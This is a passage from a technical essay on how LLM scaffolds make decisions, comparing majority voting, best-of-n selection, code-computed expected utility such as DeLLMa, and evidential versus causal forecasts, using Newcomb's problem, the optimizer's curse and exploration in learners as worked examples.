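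- A sample that reasons evidentially treats its own vote as evidence about the others, since they come from the same model and prompt. A vote for one box makes a one-boxing majority more likely, and with it a full box. The jury argument doesn't apply, because it assumes that the other votes stay fixed whatever this voter does.
- A sample that follows functional decision theory regards all 25 votes as runs of one procedure and chooses for all of them at once. It votes for one box if the predictor modelled that procedure.

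The notice can therefore change the leaning that the vote strengthens. If it encourages causal reasoning and lowers the model's one-boxing rate from 60% to 40%, the 25-vote system will one-box in 15% of runs instead of 85%. An engineer using the formula should measure p with the exact prompt the deployed system will send.

### Best-of-n and the inflated winner

Best-of-n can return an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% and the most common wrong answer has 60%. A majority vote over many samples will almost certainly return the wrong answer. But with 16 samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one is correct, and best-of-n with a perfect scorer would select it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) draws the same contrast between best-of-n, which benefits from varied attempts, and voting, which benefits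 when the model concentrates its probability on the correct answer.

When a scorer makes errors, taking the maximum favours candidates whose errors are positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's excess averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

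The inflation grows with the number of candidates. If all are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the top score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.77 for 16 candidates.

Real differences between the candidates reduce the problem. If three options lie one standard deviation apart in true value, the average inflation falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also do less harm, because overrating every candidate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

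When every score is equally noisy, the candidate with the top score is still the best guess. Its inflated score causes harm mainly when code compares it with something other than the candidates. Suppose 16 treatment plans would each lose 10 compared with waiting, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The top score averages about +7.7. Code that acts whenever the top score is above zero, the value of waiting, will act in about 94% of runs and lose 10 each time it acts.

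Noise also affects choices in Newcomb's problem, much more under causal decision theory than under evidential decision theory. In the eight-line loop, the causal scores were 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10,000, the code picks two boxes only 53% of the time. The evidential scores were 900,000 and 101,000, so the same errors almost never change the choice. A system that one-boxes in about half of its runs may therefore have a causal scorer with too much noise.

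Repeated candidates make this worse. Suppose the model proposes one-boxing 15 times and two-boxing once, and the causal scorer rates all 16 separately. One-boxing then gets 15 chances at a lucky score, so two-boxing wins only about 7% of the time, even though the scorer favors it. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes more generally that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer stays random, much like the model that supplies the answers. Averaging the scores for each distinct action removes the advantage of repetition and brings two-boxing's win rate back up to about 54%. More scoring calls per action, or a calculation in code, would reduce the remaining noise.

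Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation and choosing by the adjusted values. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Hu and Tang give one answer for systems that can measure their own noise. If true values have variance s² and the independent errors have variance e², the winner's real lead over the average candidate is the measured lead multiplied by s² / (s² + e²), so half of the measured lead is real when the two variances are equal.

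Hu and Tang tested this on models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the code kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Adjusting the leads brought their average to within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without adjustment. However, stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve the final results of whole runs. To estimate the total gain, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on questions not used for selection. With 64 such questions the average bias disappears, though a single estimate is still off by about six points.

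### Voting and best-of-n compared

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared majority vote with selection by the model on the same samples. Three Qwen2.5 models each wrote eight solutions to each of 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each model then picked the solution it judged best from its own eight, while a separate tally found the most common answer.

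| Model and test | Accuracy when the model picks | Accuracy when code counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Majority voting did better in every row, but the differences at 7 billion parameters are too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest model did poorly partly because it picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time. The judge saw all eight solutions in one prompt, so the experiment does not cover scaffolds that score each candidate separately. It also does not cover trained scorers, and Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a trained scorer beat voting at 7 billion parameters. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones, and voting's advantage was already shrinking as model size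 increased.

*KARL* (2026), a paper by Databricks researchers, describes an agent that searches large collections of documents. The researchers compared a plain vote, best-of-n and a weighted vote on BrowseComp-Plus, where each question asks for one entity that meets several conditions. A trained scorer rated each sample, and the weighted vote chose the answer whose samples had the highest total score. The weighted vote was the most accurate, at 70.4%, so using the scores improved on counting alone. Best-of-n did worse, which suggests that combining evidence from several attempts is safer than trusting the single highest score. *Majority of the Bests* combines voting and best-of-n differently. It takes the top-scoring answer from each of many subsets of the samples, then picks the most common of those answers.

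Voting requires answers that the code can group, which rules out long reports. For those, the Databricks system gives all the answers to the model and asks it to write a final one. On questions about internal company notes, with five attempts per question, the final answer was better than any of the five in 23.7% of cases. With this method, the model's weights determine the final answer rather than the code, and that answer may not match any of the earlier ones.

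A weighted vote suits scores that estimate the chance of being correct, as the Databricks scores do. It can go wrong when the scores are expected payoffs. If three candidates recommend one-boxing and score 500,000 each, and two recommend two-boxing and score 501,000 each, one-boxing totals 1,500,000 and two-boxing totals 1,002,000. The code one-boxes because the model proposed it more often, even though each two-boxing candidate scored higher.

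## Expected value computed by the code

Best-of-n code compares whatever scores it receives, but a scaffold can also compute the scores itself. The model supplies probabilities and values, and the code multiplies each value by its probability, adds the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. EDT, CDT and FDT all maximise expected utility and differ in the probabilities they use as weights, so describing the system as an expected utility maximiser is fair but doesn't show which of them it follows. The first line of code to check is therefore the one that requests a forecast from the model.

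### DeLLMa, step by step

DeLLMa, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, spells out every part of the calculation. The user provides a goal, a list of actions and some background text. In one set of test problems, a Californian farmer wants the most revenue from ten acres, the actions are fruits to plant, and the background comes from a government report on the fruit market. The system then works as follows:

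1. The model lists unknown factors that affect the goal, with a few possible values for each. For seven fruits there are 16 factors: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield of each fruit. A state is one combination of values. With three values per factor, there are about 43 million states.
2. The model rates each value on a six-point scale that runs from "very likely" to "very unlikely".
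3. Code turns the words into numbers, from 6 down to 1, and divides by their total. If continued drought is "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant one "unlikely", the scores of 6, 4 and 2 become 50%, 33% and 17%. The code treats the factors as independent and draws a sample of states.
4. Code pairs each sampled state with every action and sends the pairs to the model in overlapping batches. The model ranks each batch by how well it serves the user's goal.
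5. Code splits the rankings into pairwise comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. This standard method gives each item i a number uᵢ, chosen so that i beats j with probability exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)). The fitted numbers serve as utilities.
6. Code averages the utilities for each action over the sampled states and picks the action with the highest average.

The model never chooses an action, and a person can check every number behind the code's choice. A system that only acts is harder to check. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's beliefs about a state from preferences that vary with the same evidence.

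The third step is crude because it limits how high a probability can be. The most lopsided forecast over three values is 6, 1 and 1, so no value can have a probability above 75%. With two values the limit is 6/7, or about 86%, which is below the 90% in Newcomb's problem.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems. There is one farming problem for each combination of two or more fruits from a list of seven, and the right answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock problems, the task is to choose which stock to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell on December 29, given two years of monthly prices.

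With GPT-4 and its best settings, DeLLMa found the best fruit in 73.3% of the farming problems and the best stock in 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 33.3% and 35.0% with a plain prompt. Random guessing would score about 30% on the farming problems.

The problems are less varied than their number suggests, because one year's ranking of seven fruits determines all 120 farming answers. A system given only the name of the top-ranked fruit could get 63 of them right, because that fruit is the correct answer whenever it is an option.

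The forecasts also made little difference to GPT-4's results. In a version with fewer samples, replacing the forecasts with equal probabilities lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120. Most of the gain seems to have come from making the model compare actions across many concrete scenarios. Claude 3 depended on its forecasts more, and its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5% without them.

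These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Repeating the tests with 2026 models would require new problems, because those models' training data very likely covers the 2022 harvest and the share prices of December 2023. *PlanU* (2025) also points out that DeLLMa makes no use of feedback such as rewards, so it has no way to learn from its mistakes.

### What the formula leaves out

DeLLMa's code picks the action a with the highest value of

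Σ P(θ | C) × U(θ, a), summed over every state θ,

where C is the background text. The utility depends on the action, but the probability does not. The forecasting prompt in Liu and colleagues matches this formula. It asks about next season's climate, prices and yields without saying what the farmer will plant. That is reasonable for a ten-acre farm, whose harvest won't move the price of avocados.

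Action-free forecasts like these are common, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* writes expected utility in the same form. Such forecasts suit medical diagnosis, for instance, because the doctor's decision doesn't change which condition the patient already has.

If the model lists two states for Newcomb's problem, "opaque box full" and "opaque box empty", the dominance argument applies. The code then takes both boxes, whatever probability the model gives to the opaque box being full. Describing the predictor in the background text as right 90% or 100% of the time might change that probability, but the code would use the new figure for both actions.

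Sampling error can't make the code one-box either, because the code pairs the same sampled states with both actions. In the best-of-n example, noise in separate scores made a causal scorer one-box almost half the time. Here, only mistakes in the rankings could cause one-boxing.

Suppose the programmer replaces P(θ | C) with P(θ | a, C), the probability of the state given both the action and the background. The code now requests one forecast for each action. If the model assigns a full box a probability of 90% given one-boxing and 10% given two-boxing, the system takes one box. The programmer only has to change the forecasting prompt and the sampling, since each action now needs its own set of states. The final step still averages and takes the maximum. This assumes that the model's answers treat the action as evidence about the state, as the formula requires.

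DeLLMa's word scale and rankings can still affect the result. A ranking shows that $1,000,000 is better than $1,000, but not by how much. Suppose the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, with 3 for $1,001,000, 2 for $1,000,000, 1 for $1,000 and 0 for nothing. One-boxing then wins only if the probability that the predictor is right exceeds 75%, compared with 50.05% when the code uses dollars. If the model rates a correct forecast "very likely" and a wrong one "very unlikely", the code converts the ratings to a probability of 86% and the system takes one box. If the ratings are "likely" and "unlikely", the code converts their scores of 5 and 2 to 71% and the system takes both boxes. The system uses evidential probabilities in both cases, so its two-boxing would not be evidence of CDT. A builder who knows the payoffs should enter them directly.

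### States that the action influences

The action-free formula two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory does, but the two can differ in other cases, such as a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 100 to the student, and the effort of studying subtracts 10. The chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.5 without.

Suppose the model lists the states "pass" and "fail" and gives a single probability p of passing. The code then computes

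- study: 100p − 10
- don't study: 100p

and advises against studying for every value of p. The student in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example made the same mistake. With a separate forecast for each action, studying is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and not studying is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. EDT and CDT both recommend studying, assuming that study is what raises the chance of passing. The action-free program follows neither theory here.

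The action-free formula gives the causal answer only if the action can't influence which state is true. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1981 version of CDT on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies how the things the chooser cares about depend causally on what she does. "The student will pass" is not a dependency hypothesis, because studying can make it true. If studying never causes anyone to fail, the exam has three:

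| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 0.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Passes only with study | 0.4 | 90 | 0 |
| Fails either way | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |

The probabilities don't depend on the action, so DeLLMa's formula can use them directly. They add up to a 0.9 chance of passing with study and 0.5 without, and the formula gives an expected value of 80 for studying and 50 for not studying.

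In Newcomb's problem, "full" and "empty" already meet Lewis's condition, because the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. But a model might list different states, such as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The same action-free code then arrives at the evidential figures, $900,000 and $101,000, and takes one box. Once the contents are fixed, the chooser's action determines whether the predictor was right, so these states break Lewis's condition. The four combinations of states and forecasts give these results:

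| States | Forecast | Newcomb's problem | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or empty; pass or fail | One for all actions | Two boxes | Don't study |
| Full or empty; pass or fail | One per action, as evidence | One box | Study |
| Dependency hypotheses | One for all actions | Two boxes | Study |
| Predictor right or wrong | One for all actions | One box | – |

The second row follows EDT and the third follows CDT. In DeLLMa, the model writes the list of states, and how it words them can change which theory the system appears to follow, even though the formula stays the same. A builder who wants CDT should hard-code the list or check that the action could not change any of the states.

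An action's influence on the probability of an outcome can be easy to miss. Slides by Liu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a homeowner who faces a 5% risk of fire with or without insurance. The expected utility is 455,000 with insurance and 450,100 without. If insured owners are less careful and their risk rises to 5.6%, the expected utility of insurance drops to 449,600 and it becomes the worse choice. A single forecast of the fire risk can't represent this difference in risk between insured and uninsured owners.

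A diagram can help a builder find such cases. *LAMDA*, a later workflow, has a language model draft an influence diagram, which shows the decisions, uncertainties and values in a problem and the links between them. An arrow from "study" to "pass" would show that the code needs a forecast for each action.

### The model as a sensor

DeLLMa takes its probabilities from the model's own ratings. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025), the model only reads a text and answers a fixed set of questions, and a "Bayesian engine" written in code does the rest. In one example, an engineer wants to know whether customer-service conversations solved the customer's problem. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether the customer understood the solution.

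The engine contains three things that the builder supplies:

- a prior, π(x), which is the probability of each state x before the model has read anything;
- a likelihood, O(y | x), which is how often the model gives the answers y when the state is x;
- a utility, r(x, u), for taking action u in state x.

When the answers y arrive, the code applies Bayes' rule,

P(x | y) = O(y | x) × π(x) / Σ O(y | x′) × π(x′), summed over every state x′,

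and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the result.

Suppose 20% of conversations leave the problem unsolved. The model flags 90% of those and 15% of the rest. After a flag, the probability that the problem is unsolved is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12), or 60%. If a follow-up call costs 5 and leaving a problem unsolved costs 20, not calling has an expected cost of 12, so the code orders the call.

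The model never has to state a probability, and its errors don't harm the calculation as long as the builder has measured them. Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest measuring the errors by running the model on synthetic or public texts for which the true state is known. The measurements may stop being accurate if the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes.

The engine can also process a stream of texts by using each result as the prior for the next. This works only if each text adds separate information. If the same complaint arrives twice and the code updates twice, the second update raises a 60% probability to 90% with no new evidence.

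This formula is action-free too, so an engine with the states "full" and "empty" takes both boxes. The builder can make it evidential by having it treat each candidate action as a further observation. Suppose half of all choosers take one box. Then 90% of those who face a full box take one box, and 10% of those who face an empty box do. With a prior of 50% that the box is full, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 90% that it is full if the candidate action is one-boxing, and 10% if it is two-boxing. Whether the engine follows EDT or CDT therefore depends on whether the code adds the candidate action to y.

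### The formula in the prompt

Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, moves the whole calculation into the model. The prompt defines the quantities that matter and gives a formula to maximise, such as

O(a) = E[X₁ | A = a] × E[X₂ | A = a],

where a is a possible answer. It tells the model to generate candidates, estimate each part for each candidate, work out O(a), and return the best. The surrounding code only has to read the reply.

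Marom tested this on film recommendations with 20 users and 20 queries per user. The model saw a user's first 100 ratings and had to pick ten films from the next 50. A pick counted as correct if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it 4 or 5. The formula multiplied the expected rating by the probabilities of the two genres.

| Share of the ten picks that were correct | Plain request | Strict request | Formula |
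|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

The gain over the better of the two ordinary requests is about half a film in ten, and some of it may come from clearer wording. A request for "comedy and romance movies" could mean films of either genre, whereas multiplying the probabilities makes clear that a film must belong to both. The experiment also didn't test a version in which code did the multiplication, so it can't show whether the models carried out the procedure accurately.

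Multiplying separate estimates is valid here only if they are independent given the answer. Marom also gives a version for chains of prerequisites, and advises defining each quantity as something observable. For example, whether the user opens the app at least three times in the next week is easier to estimate than whether the user is happy.

The notation E[U | A = a] comes from evidential decision theory (EDT), but EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) agree in Marom's setting, because he draws each task as a diagram in which everything else depends on the answer and nothing influences it. Newcomb's problem doesn't fit this diagram, because whatever the predictor studied influences both the forecast and the choice. A builder who used the diagram anyway would have to draw the box's contents as depending on the answer. If the model then put the chance that the box is full at 90% given one-boxing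 and 10% given two-boxing, the system would take one box.

### Separate calls for separate skills

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests whether models do this kind of arithmetic without a formula. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a scoring rule, such as 1 point for a correct answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds 8/9 (88.9%).

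The researchers read 100 sampled replies to science questions and found expected-value reasoning in only four. One model put its confidence at 95%, which makes answering worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, but reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain. The models could do the calculation, since 95 of 100 replies used expected values when the question was a pure gamble with a prize in one of four boxes.

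The remedy was to split the work into three calls. The first answers the question, the second states a confidence, and the third receives both and decides whether to answer. Average scores for six models under the 1 and −8 rule were as follows, where a perfect score is 1:

| Test | One prompt with the scoring rule | One prompt with three steps | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
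| MedQA (medical exams) | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps in one prompt made little difference, but splitting them into separate calls helped on all three tests. The three-call average was still below 0 on MedQA and GPQA, so a program that always declined would have scored higher, at 0. When guessing at random had a positive expected score, always answering was the best policy, and the plain prompt with no option to decline did best. The main tests used models from 2024, but *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also reports that two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still needed the separate calls.

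The third call still goes to the model, but a programmer could replace it with one line of code that answers if the stated confidence exceeds 88.9%. This would guarantee that the system applied the scoring rule, though it wouldn't correct an inflated confidence. Some models might not need the replacement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examined decisions in which profit depended on completing contracts, and found them approximately rational given the models' own stated chances of success. For such models, replacing the last step with code would help little, and better estimates of success would matter more.

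### What each design commits its builder to

The four designs divide the calculation differently, and each relies on its own assumptions:

| Design | Source of probabilities | Source of utilities | Does the sum | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | Model, one forecast for all actions | Model's rankings | Code | The action doesn't influence the states, and rankings capture how much outcomes differ |
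| Bayesian engine | Builder's prior and error rates, updated with the model's answers | Builder | Code | The action doesn't influence the states, and the error rates still hold |
| UtilityMax Prompting | Model, one estimate per answer | Builder's formula | Model | The model follows the formula, and its parts combine as written |
| Three separate calls | Model's stated confidence | Payoffs in the prompt | Model | The confidence is accurate, and the last call uses it |

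In the first two designs, an engineer can switch between action-free and action-dependent probabilities by editing the program, and the change applies to every later decision. In UtilityMax Prompting, the engineer has to change the prompt instead, and the model may not follow it. That design is easier to check if the model returns each estimate separately and code does the multiplication. If the option with the highest expected value in the code differs from the answer the model would have returned, the model did not follow the formula.

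## Whether the model's forecast treats an action as evidence or as a cause

When code prompts a model for a separate forecast for each action, the forecast may reflect what usually accompanies the action or what the action would cause. The code can't distinguish the two, because it receives only a number for each action and picks the action with the highest one. Which kind of forecast the model produces depends on the records it learned from and on how the prompt is worded.

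### A loop over actions

A proposal from 2023 turns a sequence model, which is trained to continue records, into an EDT agent. Each record lists a situation, the action someone took and the reward that followed. To make a decision, the code adds each possible action to the current situation in turn and reads off the reward the model expects next:

```
1  for each a in actions:
2      score[a] = reward the model expects after (situation, a)
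3  choice = the action with the highest score
```

Line 2 conditions on the action as it would on any other text, so score[a] estimates E[U | a]. Line 3 therefore applies the evidential rule, as Oesterheld's overseer does when it scores actions by E[U | a].

Language models suit this loop because they predict actions and results in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates with an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues regard these idealised agents as a theoretical model of today's agents, whose underlying models also predict actions and observations jointly.

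The loop has an evidential form, but its recommendation depends on the data the model learned from. Suppose the data came from people who faced Newcomb's problem and chose as they liked. One-boxers averaged $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so the loop takes one box. Suppose instead that the people tossed a coin to decide, the predictor could not foresee the toss, and half of the opaque boxes were full. One-boxers then averaged $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000, so the same loop takes both boxes.

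### Learning from an expert who knows more

Records can also mislead the loop in everyday decisions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. The records show the trades and the profits but not what the trader saw. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that a profit follows every purchase this trader makes.

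Suppose rises and falls are equally likely, a correct trade gains $100, a wrong one loses $100, and a savings account pays a certain $10. From the trader's records, Bayes' rule gives

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1,

and therefore

E[U | buy] = 1 × $100 + 0 × (−$100) = $100.

Selling also scores $100, so the loop trades. But the system doesn't have access to what the trader saw. Half of its trades lose money and the average return is $0, so it would have done better with the savings account. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the forecast is already accurate about the trader.

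Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had analysed the same error in a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Their model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is. When the model itself picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is 50%.

They call this a self-delusion and suggest that it contributes to false statements by language models. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper happens to output "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on simple games, so it remains unclear how much this explains about full-scale language models. A scaffold could cause a similar error if its scoring prompt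 presents each candidate as the choice of a competent agent. The model may then infer that the agent had good reasons for the choice.

### Cutting the link or correcting the probabilities

Ortega and colleagues solve the problem by treating the system's own action as an intervention. For a hidden state θ, the two kinds of expected utility are

- E[U | a] = Σ P(θ | a) × E[U | θ, a]
- E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(θ) × E[U | θ, a],

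each summed over every state θ. They differ only in the probability of the state. Cutting the link from the hidden state to the action means that buying no longer says anything about the price:

E[U | do(buy)] = 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $0.

Selling also comes to $0, so the system chooses the savings account.

The calculation requires information that the records lack. They don't show what happens when someone buys before a fall, because the trader never did so. They also don't show that the hidden state influenced the action and not the reverse, so someone has to supply the causal diagram. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with their two boxes. If choosing a box caused the prize to be in it, the records would look the same, but the correct value of P(prize | do(a)) would be 100% instead of 50%.

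The correction is unnecessary if the prompt contains everything the expert saw, because E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] are equal once θ is known. The simplest fix is therefore often to give the model the missing information.

A defender of EDT can reply that the theory never recommended the trade. The records describe a trader who saw the hidden state, but the system's evidence includes the fact that it did not, so its own purchase is no evidence of a rise. With P(rise | buy) corrected to 0.5, EDT also gives buying an expected value of $0. The loop's mistake is like that of someone who notices that sick people visit doctors and stays home to have evidence of being healthy. On this view, the do-operator is a convenient way to describe a situation in which nothing links the hidden state to the action, and a programmer can use it without accepting CDT.

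The two corrections give different answers when a link between the action and the hidden state remains. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor has studied this particular system and forecasts its choices with 90% accuracy:

| Case | Uncorrected records | Probabilities corrected for this system | Link cut with do(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Trade | Save | Save |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes |

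A builder who adds do(a) to stop a trading system from misreading expert records also changes what the system does in Newcomb's problem. The trading results can't show which correction the builder made.

### Retraining on the system's own actions

A developer can avoid both corrections by training the model on the results of its own actions, because those results come from an agent that lacks the expert's knowledge.

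Douglas and colleagues tested this with a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in the training data knew all 15, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to expect success even after its own guesses at those five. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the distance between its forecast that the lock would open and the true probability from 1.386 to 0.177, where 0 is a perfect match. The extra training mainly improved the model's forecasts, as its accuracy at the game rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

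Retraining can also correct forecasts about the system's own later choices. In another game from the same paper, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the records come from players who chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won. The model then forecasts the later choices of a random player, so the loop starts with a heart, even though the system could win for certain by choosing three diamonds.

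Douglas and colleagues studied a method related to the loop, in which the code tells the model that the player will win and has it predict the player's action, instead of comparing actions. In the card game, the predicted share of diamonds on the first turn starts at 1/3. If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own winning games, the share rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 over the next three rounds. They prove that such retraining approaches the best possible policy if the starting policy gives every action some chance and the environment responds only to the player's actions. Newcomb's predictor violates the second condition, because it responds to its prediction of the player's action.

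### Forecasts about actions never taken

A system retrained on the results of its own actions gets no data about the actions it never takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose its model forecasts $5 for taking the $5 and, wrongly, $0 for taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 and receives $5, as forecast. Since it never takes the $10, no result contradicts the false forecast, and every forecast it tests proves correct.

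Conditional probability doesn't rule out the false forecast, because it has no value for an action that the agent is certain not to take.

The error can even follow from valid logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice pays. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. It would therefore take the $5 if it proved the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

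1. If the agent found a proof of the statement, it would take the $5.
2. The first half would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that any statement with this property is provable.

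Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Even if the agent is slightly uncertain about its own behavior, it may still misjudge an action it rarely takes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Turning right is then evidence of damage, so the agent forecasts a bad outcome for turning right and keeps turning left. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a related difficulty for an idealised agent that uses one predictor for both its actions and its observations. The predictor does not select the actions, and useful guarantees about the action sequence were hard to obtain.

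A language model's training data includes enough about money for the model to get the five-and-ten problem right. The risk of error is greater for actions specific to one environment, such as an unusual command in a company's internal software, because the system's own log may be the only source of information about them.

### What random exploration reveals

The usual fix is to have the code occasionally take a random action, for example in 5% of decisions. The first time the agent takes the $10 by chance, the result contradicts the false forecast. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, because it could then assume that what it learns applies only to exploration.

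Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action consistently. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a rare, random theft, which could be profitable, but would not hire someone whose policy is to steal.

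Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor knows what the system usually does but can't foresee its random choices. Suppose the system usually takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box in 90% of rounds, including the rounds in which the system happens to explore. The log then shows these averages:

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- random two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

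The log favours two-boxing by $1,000, although a system that always took both boxes would average only $101,000.

Value-based learners estimate each action's value, update the estimates from results, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable here, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whenever the predictor expects one-boxing. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because when the system usually takes both boxes, doing so averages $101,000, compared with $100,000 for a random one-boxing round.

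Some learners never settle on one action, so the theorem does not imply that every learner ends up two-boxing. Suppose the log contains 20 random two-boxing rounds that averaged $901,000. The system switches to two-boxing, the predictor now predicts this and usually leaves the opaque box empty, and the next round most likely pays only $1,000. That result lowers the two-boxing average to about $858,000, so a system that averages all its past results goes back to one-boxing. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run behaviour allow a learner that takes one box in nearly every round and occasionally takes both.

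In other problems, some learners can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects the traveller to go. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks its highest-rated action except when exploring never mixes the two evenly, so it can't settle.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition, which applies only to the actions it still takes. Always taking one box meets this condition, because the learner no longer finds out what taking both would pay. The lack of exploration that keeps an agent taking the $5 bill can therefore also keep it taking one box, which earns far more than taking both.

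This assumes that the predictor can't foresee the random choices. If it foresees them with 90% accuracy, the average payoff in the log is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, and the learner has no difficulty. Bell and colleagues consider their assumption more realistic for AI. Someone who reads a program's source code can learn how often it takes each action without being able to predict a particular random draw.

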